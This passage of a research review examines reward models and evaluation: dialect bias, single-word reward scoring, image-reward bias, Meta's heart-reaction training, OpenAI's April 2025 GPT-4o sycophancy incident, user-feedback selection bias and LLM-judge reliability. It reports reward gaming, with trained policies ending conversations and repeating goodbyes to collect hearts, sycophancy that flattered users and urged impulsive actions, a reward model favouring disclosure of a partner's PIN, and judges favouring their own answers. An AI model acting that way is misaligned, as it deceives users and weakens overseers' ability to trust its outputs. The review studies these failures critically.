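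Their illustrations of the harm show another limitation. Asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model preferred a refusal. For the dialect version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that gave a PIN. In two further examples, about a blood test and a sick dog, the prompt was identical in both versions, so the model's choice changed only because the rules had altered the answers. A dialect speaker who receives answers in mainstream English would not encounter this problem. Rewriting only the prompt would be closer to that person's experience.

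### The same answer to a question in another dialect

Elle had ten reward models score the same correct answer to each of 1,200 reasoning problems twice, once after the question in standard American English and once after the question in African American Language. Eight models gave significantly different average scores for the two versions. On average, five of these models scored the answers higher after the standard question, and three scored them higher after the dialect question.

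The direction also depended on the task:

| Task | Average score after the standard question minus average score after the dialect question |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These differences are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and they pool models that use very different scales. The direction differed between two reward models from the same developer. The gap was +0.41 for the one built on the base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 for the one built on the instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests. Elle concludes that reward models have an incoherent dialect bias, not a uniform penalty.

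However, a valid reward model doesn't have to give the same score in both cases, because only differences between scores for the same prompt matter. The invented scores in the table, for a right and a wrong answer, show how misleading the average can be.

| Reward model | Standard question, right and wrong answers | Dialect question, right and wrong answers | Gap in Elle's test | Effect on best-of-n |
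|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.6 and 0.1 | 0.4 | None |
| B | 2.0 and 0.5 | 2.0 and 2.3 | 0 | Picks the wrong answer for the dialect question |

Model A treats both users alike but fails the test, while model B gives the dialect speaker a worse answer and passes. A better test would check whether the right answer still scores higher than a wrong one when the dialect of the question changes. Researchers could run it on the same problems by adding a wrong answer to each. Until they do, the changing signs in Elle's results are weak evidence about how training would go.

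Elle also scored pieces of words as standalone answers to a request for the greatest thing ever. Pieces that appeared only in dialect texts scored higher than those that appeared only in standard texts, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. A dislike of dialect words would produce the opposite result, but the two lists also differ in meaning. The dialect list includes "wanna" and "lil", while the standard list includes "regardless" and "Calculate", which is a poor answer to that request in any dialect. The result does support Elle's narrower conclusion that a model's scores for isolated words don't predict how it treats whole texts.

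### Scoring every one-word answer

Elle borrowed this method from Christian, Kirk and colleagues' *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each score every entry in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 words and word pieces for models built on Llama and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

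The lowest scores mostly went to fragments of computer code, violent words and slurs, but some went to ordinary terms for groups of people. One Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" a score of −11.3, slightly below "jihadists", and "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring answers for a Gemma-based model. "Pathologist" was too, which suggests that some of these low scores are erratic.

Christian and colleagues think the scores for groups come from training for harmlessness, in which such terms appear disproportionately often in the answers that annotators reject. The toxicity filter would be making the same mistake when it flags harmless text containing the word "gay". They also used a search algorithm to find short sequences with very low scores, and "Jews" was among the results both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. The word should score low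 as an answer to the second question, but its low score on both suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group, not only hostile ones.

To compare the scores with human judgements, the team used EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 topics. The reward models scored each of these topics as an answer to a similar question. Agreement between the models' rankings and the website's, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.29 means a reward model and the website put about 65% of pairs of topics in the same order. The reward models' rankings were more similar to each other, with an average tau of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs in the same order.

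The largest disagreements included sexual topics and "Black people", which ranked around 200th on the website but around 6,600th on average for the reward models. The website is an imperfect criterion, though, because its users are volunteers who may not represent anyone else, they see a picture of each topic, and asking which topic they "rank higher" is vague. A reward model may also give "Black people" a low score because it is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

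Nobody trains a policy to give one-word answers to such questions, so these results are more useful for suggesting problems than for measuring them. The obvious next step is to test full answers the way researchers tested sentiment systems, by changing only the group named and checking whether the score changes.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

Two of the ten reward models had the same developer and preference data, but the one built on Gemma ranked variations of "love" highest and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the underlying language model caused the difference.

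One study used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (the pursuit of individual goals) and communion (relationships with others). Across 27 positive questions, such as one about the greatest thing ever, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, a Gemma-based model's top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

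The same pattern appeared in the language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. To show this, the team treated the difference between two language models as a reward. If *p* is the probability that Gemma gives an answer and *q* is the probability that Llama gives it, then ln(*q*/*p*) is, up to a scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under the usual drift penalty. This works badly for answers that neither model would ever give. If *p* is one in a billion and *q* is one in a million, the reward is 6.9, although both models practically never write the answer. They therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

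score = ½(*p* + *q*) × ln(*q*/*p*)

The score for this useless answer is about 0.0000035, while an answer that Gemma gives 10% of the time and Llama gives 40% of the time scores 0.35. On the actual models, "Freedom" scored highest of any answer and "Love" scored among the lowest. The team compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair.

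They also trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data, and report that the difference was surprisingly durable as they varied the source and amount of data. A reward model's values therefore depend partly on the developer's choice of base model, even if the preference data represents everyone perfectly. Accuracy on held-out preference labels won't necessarily reveal this influence. But the evidence again consists mostly of single words, which are an indirect guide to what a policy would learn to write.

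### Image reward models under optimisation

Developers of image generators also use reward models. Some predict which picture people would choose, and others rate how well a picture matches its description. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens to the people in the pictures when a system optimises these scores.

The generators in the study turn random noise into a picture. The method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the noise step by step to raise the reward model's score. If the reward model measured only image quality, the picture should get sharper or match its description better, and the person in it should stay much the same.

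In one experiment, the prompts named the person's race and gender, and a classifier checked the images for sexual content. Optimising for PickScore, a model of human preferences, raised the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Visible skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

In a second experiment, the starting images showed people from different groups, but the prompts didn't specify race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". After the images were optimised with either of two other preference models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images that originally showed Black people as showing White people. Optimising with ImageReward also changed the label from female to male for more than 39% of the images that originally showed women.

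In tests on sets of images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender, ImageReward and HPS generally ranked images of White people highest. When a prompt named an occupation, the scores also correlated with the share of women in that occupation. A picture of a female engineer fits the description "an engineer" just as well as a picture of a male one, so realism about the workforce doesn't justify scoring them differently.

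The exact percentages depend on classifiers that judge race, gender and sexual content from appearance, and these may make more mistakes on heavily optimised images. Adjusting the noise directly may also find flaws that picking the best of several images would not. Still, this is stronger evidence than the dialect studies provide, because it includes the optimised system's outputs, while neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle trained a policy.

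It is also unclear how much of the fault lies with the scorers. PickScore's training data came from anonymous web users who typed prompts and chose the image they preferred. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an analysis that found gender and racial preferences in the human choices behind both PickScore and HPS. If those users preferred sexualised pictures of women, PickScore may have learned their preferences accurately.

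### Annotators from too few groups

A developer can't detect this kind of problem by testing a scorer on held-back labels from the same annotators, because if those annotators are prejudiced, a reward model that reproduces their prejudice will score well. Mire and colleagues point out that the public knows little about who annotated most preference datasets. They cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which tweets in African American Language were more likely to be labeled "offensive", and a 2022 study by the same group on how annotators' identities and beliefs affect their toxicity labels.

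PRISM, published by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, is one of the few preference datasets that document their annotators' demographics in detail, so researchers can check whether groups differ in their preferences. Mire and colleagues note that such efforts have focused more on diversity between countries than on dialects within a country.

Recruiting a more representative set of annotators has limited benefit when groups have different preferences. Suppose 70% of people in group A prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, but 20% of people in group B do. A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it can only learn the average preference of whoever labelled the data. The table shows what it would learn and how often it would correctly predict each group's choices.

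| Group B's share of annotators | Annotators who prefer the blunt answer | Score of the blunt answer minus the gentle one | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | +0.62 | 70% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 30% | 80% |

With 10% of annotators from group B, overall accuracy on held-back labels is 65%, which would not raise concern, but the scorer is wrong about four out of five people in group B. Raising group B's share to half shifts most of the errors to group A and lowers overall accuracy to 55%. A single score per answer can't serve both groups, so the developer has to let the score depend on the user or decide whose preference should prevail.

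The developer can't discover any of this without knowing which group each label came from. With a separate human-labelled sample for each group, the developer could also check whether the scorer's errors differ between groups.

The same distinction applies to dialect. Suppose speakers of African American Language rank answers to their own questions, and a reward model predicts their rankings poorly. The scorer is at fault, unless the model predicts its original annotators' rankings of those answers well, in which case the criterion is at fault. Mire and colleagues can't separate these possibilities because they carried over the original labels and did not ask speakers of the dialect which answer they preferred.

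### Whether dialects should get equal scores

Testing whether two versions of a text get the same score seems to assume that they should. This assumption is reasonable when the versions are user questions that ask for the same thing in different dialects. For both versions, a reward model should normally rank a given set of answers in the same order and by similar margins, even if the absolute scores differ.

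The case for equal scores is weaker when the answers themselves differ in dialect, because users may care which dialect an answer uses. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable, less trustworthy and less appropriate for its role than one that used standard English. They also cite research in which speakers said they were frustrated at having to switch to mainstream English to get good results from language technology. The two findings are compatible, since people may want a system to understand their dialect without wanting it to imitate them.

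A reward model that scores mainstream answers higher when the prompt is in dialect might therefore match what many speakers want. But speakers' views vary considerably, and an effect size can't show whether a particular reward model's preference is right. Mire and colleagues sensibly argue that speakers should have the power to decide.

Equal average scores would also be too weak a standard. A scorer that gives every text the same number meets it, and so can one whose errors in opposite directions cancel out, as happened with some of the sentiment systems that passed the name test.

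A better standard compares how accurately the reward model predicts each group's own choices. Equal accuracy isn't always the right target, though, because a developer could achieve it by making the scorer worse for the group it currently predicts best. Groups can also differ in how much their members agree. If members of one group agree with each other on 80% of pairs and members of another on 65%, no scorer can be expected to predict both equally well. Each group's accuracy is therefore most informative alongside its members' rate of agreement.

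## User reactions as rewards

A company that runs a chatbot can also learn from its users. It can record, at little cost, when they press a heart or a thumb under an answer, copy it, complain about it or leave. Like the star ratings on film reviews, these reactions are labels that don't require paid annotators, and they come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. But few users react, and those who do may be reacting to something other than the quality of the answer.

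### Meta's heart-reaction model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used people's reactions to its chatbot, Meta AI, to train new versions of the company's language model. Users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages.

The team wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and associated with long-term satisfaction. They used retention as evidence of satisfaction, counting new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. They compared retention with first-day reactions, controlling for factors such as how many prompts the user had sent. The odds of retention were 8% higher when the share of answers that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher. The same difference in the share that got a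 thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share that got a thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

The scorer, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and whether the answer got a heart. Hearts are so rare that the team oversampled examples with them to make up 10% of the total. The scorer's output is therefore much higher than the real heart rate, but it can still be used to compare answers.

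Reward models usually learn from two answers to the same prompt, whereas each heart reaction is to a single answer, and the answers come from unrelated conversations. To test whether this matters, the team randomly kept one answer from each pair in a public preference dataset, labelled as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing between answers than one trained on the pairs.

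That test leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a scorer can predict real hearts partly from the conversation rather than the quality of the answer. Real hearts cluster in certain conversations, such as those about companionship or personal writing, and often come at the end of a conversation. In the test, each prompt was equally likely to keep its good answer or its bad one, so the prompt gave no clue to the label.

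The team combined the heart score with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, trained on annotators' preferences. They fixed the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, and trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy with heart weights of 0 (baseline), 0.1 (moderate) and 0.3 (aggressive). Each reward had its own prompts, and training repeatedly selected the best of four answers, with a penalty for drift. Users seldom react to a refusal with a heart, and the heart scorer had a known bias that sometimes penalised justified refusals, so the safety reward had to compensate. Filtering the scorer's training data barely reduced this bias.

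### How well the score predicted hearts

On 5,000 later conversations, the scorer rated a message with a heart above a message without one 85% of the time. Its scores correlated with length at only 0.10.

Part of the 85% may come from the conversation before the message being scored. Suppose a tenth of messages reply to a user who has just said thank you, and these get hearts 11 times as often as the rest. A scorer that only checked whether the user had said thank you would reach 73%, counting ties as half. It would be useless in training because it would give every answer to a prompt the same score.

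The strongest evidence comes from comparing whole models. Ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on the heart score, had each been given to randomly chosen users in live tests. The team had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged each version's heart scores. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in the live tests. The thank-you problem can't explain this result, because every version answered the same prompts and only the answers could make the averages differ.

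Ten model versions is a small sample, but the 95% interval still runs from about 0.80 to 0.99 if we treat them as independent. The published graph omits its numbers, so outsiders can't see how much the versions differed. Still, few reward models have evidence this good, since it uses the candidate models' own answers and real users' behaviour.

### What training on the score did

The team then ran a live test of the three new versions, with at least a million prompts each.

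| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts in the live test | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violation rate | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts, so the moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 19%. The interval for the aggressive version's gain is 19% to 37%. Both intervals are calculated as if prompts were independent, and they would be wider if a few users gave many of the hearts.

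The score still predicted heart reactions after the team had optimised for it. It rose by 18% and 33%, not far from the 9.7% and 28% increases in hearts. If hearts were the true reward, there would be no over-optimisation here.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% and 56% of the time. These losses are modest, but the claim that training maintained helpfulness and safety overstates how well the aggressive version did.

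Users often give a heart when leaving a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. The trained policies tended to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

However, the goodbyes can't account for much of the gain. If a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Removing the word would have fixed the most embarrassing symptom but left most of the effect in place. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users probably did enjoy these answers more.

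### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

Ignoring hearts from dissatisfied users, the chance of a heart is the chance that the user is satisfied multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user presses the heart. Training can raise either factor. The figures in this table are invented.

| Answer | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who give a heart | Chance of a heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem and offers more help | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
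| Solves part of it and says a warm goodbye | 60% | 0.3% | 0.18% |

A scorer that perfectly predicted how often each answer gets a heart would give the worse answer twice the score. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the predictions are already correct. The correlation of 0.95 can't reveal the problem either, because it compares predicted hearts with actual hearts. COMPAS has the same weakness, since it predicts who will be arrested rather than who will commit crimes.

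The remaining evidence that hearts measure satisfaction is their association with retention, which is much weaker evidence. People who like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, even if hearts carry no information about particular answers. Even if the association were causal, raising the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. The team reports hearts from the live test but not retention, so the test doesn't show whether users were more satisfied when hearts increased.

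Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy for satisfaction and don't claim to optimise satisfaction itself. They found that the scorer was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. That seems better than a weighted sum, in which enough charm can make up for a less helpful answer.

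### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already encountered problems with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI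 had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because the company changed several things at once and reports no test that isolates their effect. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so its team could attribute the differences to that weight.

Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in live tests seemed to like it. No evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the test results over these impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

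The live tests were not fully independent of the training reward, because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If users reward agreement, a sycophantic model will score higher on both. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence against the update that OpenAI describes.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback of about 24 hours to the previous version. It said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when live tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

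### Meta's later use of user signals

Meta used user reactions more cautiously in a later project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers to predict five user signals, including hearts, thumbs, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They ended up using only two, continuation and thumbs up, and only to help select answers for the model to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators.

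The team judged the user-signal models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs up to the final answer, so the scorer prefers a wordy answer to asking what the user meant.
- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The team connects this with ChatGPT's sycophancy.
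- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the scorer can identify the use instead of judging the answer.
- The scorer pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

The paper gives no measurements of these biases, but the last two are what one would expect when labels come from different conversations.

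The annotators' preferences could mislead too. A reward model trained on annotated user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the share of users who engaged hardly changed, and engagement per engaged user fell by 2.9%. The user-signal scores had trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so they don't seem to have predicted the drop. Nie and colleagues now treat disagreement between the two reward models as a warning and try to keep win rates below 65%. That limit is based on only a handful of releases, but comparing the two models takes little effort.

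The project's own goal was engagement, which also differs from satisfaction, since a user who got what they needed might either end the conversation or continue it. A policy rewarded for hearts learns to end conversations, while rewarding continuation favors prolonging them.

### Who reacts

Reactions are also a poor guide to average quality if satisfied and dissatisfied users react at different rates. Suppose 10,000 answers receive 34 thumbs up and 66 thumbs down. Every row in this table would produce those counts.

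| Users who were satisfied | Satisfied users who react | Dissatisfied users who react |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 0.57% | 1.65% |
| 83% | 0.41% | 3.9% |

The first row shows what a developer assumes by averaging thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The last row is close to an example in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), where a deployed system had 34% positive feedback and an estimated true quality of 83%. The example comes from an earlier publication by Morandi and Viswanathan, and the 83% is a corrected estimate, not a direct measurement.

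One method for correcting biased user feedback groups conversations by topic, estimates the quality of each group, and weights the groups by how common they are among all conversations. Researchers tested it by simulating biased reactions to answers that GPT-4 had already rated. The plain average of the simulated feedback was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. The method reduced the error to 4 to 13 points when the researchers supplied rough prior estimates of how reaction rates behave, but the error was still 22 to 33 points without them. Collecting more of the same feedback can't show whether those prior estimates are right, so a wrong one could lead to a confident wrong answer.

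A difference in reaction rates does less harm in training if it is the same for every answer. If one in a thousand satisfied users gives a heart whatever the answer, ranking answers by hearts also ranks them by satisfaction. The ranking goes wrong when some answers draw more reactions than others from equally satisfied users, as goodbyes probably do.

### Modelling preference and reaction separately

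*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this with two models. One estimates *p*, the probability that a user likes an answer, and the other estimates *t*, the probability that the user acts on that preference, for example by copying the answer. The paper assumes that a user copies an answer only when they both like it and act on that preference, so the probability of a copy is *p* × *t*.

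An answer that nobody copied could belong to any of three groups: liked by a user who doesn't act, disliked by a user who would have acted, or disliked by a user who doesn't act. The probability that the user liked it anyway is

*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

Two answers each have an estimated 80% chance of being liked (*p* = 0.8), and the user copies neither. The first is a factual answer, which users copy half the time when they like it (*t* = 0.5), so the probability that the user liked it falls to 67%. The second is casual chat, which users rarely copy even when they like it (*t* = 0.05), so the probability falls only to 79%. Training counts the first answer as 67% liked and 33% disliked, updates both models, recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

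The team tested the new method on three datasets with known labels, hiding some of the positive labels to imitate missing reactions. On UltraFeedback, a scorer that treated every missing reaction as a dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true labels. The new method explained 52%, and the best existing alternative explained 48%. Fixing *t* instead of learning it reduced the new method's figure to 39%, so modelling the act of reacting helped.

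Real data give only the product of *p* and *t*. A 5% copy rate could mean that half of users like an answer and a tenth of those copy it, or that a tenth like it and half of those copy it. The formulas treat *p* and *t* symmetrically, so they can't determine which value belongs to which. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but estimating them correctly is the hard part.

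The good results may therefore depend on features of the simulation that real reactions lack. The team tested settings in which 10% to 90% of liked answers drew a reaction, far above the rate at which Meta's users give hearts. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that a positive reaction always indicates a positive preference. A heart given out of politeness would break that assumption. The best check would be to ask a random sample of users, including those who didn't react, whether the answer helped.

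### Praise and complaints in conversation

Users also give feedback in words, by praising an answer, correcting it or rephrasing their request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied this in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Feedback made up more than half of users' later messages in long conversations, but praise was rare.

Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good answer. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many came from users who tried to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Training a model towards praised answers could therefore teach it to comply with harmful requests.

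The researchers trained two small models towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, with mixed results. With LMSYS data, one model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3, while the other model improved slightly. Some of the noise came from errors in detecting feedback. On fully annotated conversations, the automatic detector found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

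Liu and colleagues then tried to use the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini either rewrite criticised answers using the complaint or answer the original request again without seeing it. Training on the rewrites gave better results than training on the new answers in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worse results in all four on WildBench. They suggest that learning to infer unstated wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

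In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback is useful and that the evaluations miss its benefits. They planted errors, such as the name of the wrong software library, in answers to 500 difficult prompts and asked two models to improve the answers. Simulated user feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

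Yet an LLM judge that was not shown the feedback preferred the larger model's unaided revisions, by 38% to 27%, with the rest tied. Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time. Liu and colleagues' results also depended on what information the evaluator was given. On LMSYS, a reward model scored the rewrite based on the complaint above the fresh answer 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% when also given the complaint.

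With real complaints, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89%, but this figure is less reliable. Another LLM judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24 (kappa), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat the real-data measure as only an approximation, because a revision can respond to a complaint without solving the problem, for example when the user doesn't give the correct answer. The planted errors are better evidence and suggest that complaints can supply information that a judge reading only the request and the answers will often miss.

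## Language models as judges

LLM judges produced AlpacaEval's win rates and many of the comparisons between trained policies described so far. Researchers usually justify these judges by showing that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. This argument dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest judge available.

### The original case on MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

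The team defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one from each kind being compared, give the same verdict on a random question. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the team counted its verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. The table shows the results for the opening questions.

| Judges | Agreement including ties (chance is 33%) | Agreement excluding ties (chance is 50%) |
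|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |

On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 was slightly behind with ties included (66% against 67%) and slightly ahead without them (85% against 82%).

Researchers usually quote the 85% figure, but it leaves out ties, which make up about a third of the votes and probably involve the hardest pairs. Beating the 81% rate at which people agree with each other is also less impressive than it sounds, because at that rate a perfect judge could agree with people as much as 89% of the time.

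Average agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly always when one was much better. A developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. People found the explanation reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their choice 34% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better, though a fluent explanation can also lead someone to abandon a correct choice.

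### How 2026 judges differ

The 2023 paper is also the usual reference for the biases of LLM judges, but its figures come from models that few people would now use.

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked language models to compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and favoured whichever answer came first 30% of the time. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer 75% of the time.

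In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, they measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when the team repeated the test, so a developer who checked only repeatability would have thought them excellent.

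Verdicts that change in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving the share near 50%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. MiniMax-M2.7, another 2026 model, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. It is therefore still worth showing a judge both orders.

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a rephrased copy of the list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges, but a correlation across ordinary answers doesn't test padding directly. When Yang and colleagues added harmless filler, they measured a bias of 0.55 for their smallest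 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

The early evidence on self-preference was weak. Zheng and colleagues found that, compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. They had too little data to draw a conclusion, and they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Later work found clearer evidence of the bias. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, cites studies in which judges favoured their own answers or those of related models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research linking the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to which model wrote it. If that is right, choosing a judge from another company won't fully solve the problem. Norman and colleagues' bias audit covered only position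 and length, so it doesn't show whether self-preference has also weakened.

Language models have improved most clearly at judging whether an answer is correct. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, but in 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem itself and used its solution as a reference. Norman and colleagues tested models on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right. GPT-4o, from 2024, picked the right answer 67% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked it 96% of the time.

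This improvement hardly shows on MT-Bench, where the same two judges agree with 83% and 85% of the untied human votes. Rankings on MT-Bench don't transfer well either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues also note that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, explains only part of the gap, because 85% agreement on a choice between two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. The 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them. If people call a tie on a fifth of pairs and the judge never does, 85% agreement on the rest gives a kappa of 0.47. Much of the gap may therefore come from judges picking a winner in pairs that people called a tie.

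### Whether a judge notices that the construct has changed

Tests of position and length bias check that a judge ignores irrelevant features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, add that a valid judge must also respond to relevant changes, so its verdict should change after an edit that alters the construct being measured and stay the same after one that doesn't.

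Their construct is overclaiming in science, which means stating more in a sentence than the evidence supports. The table adapts one of their examples, on the assumption that the evidence supports the original sentence but nothing stronger.

| Version | Sentence | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The method may improve forecasts in this basin. | |
| Reordered | In this basin, the method may improve forecasts. | No |
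| Wider scope | The method may improve forecasts in all basins. | Yes |
| Hedge removed | The method improves forecasts in this basin. | Yes |

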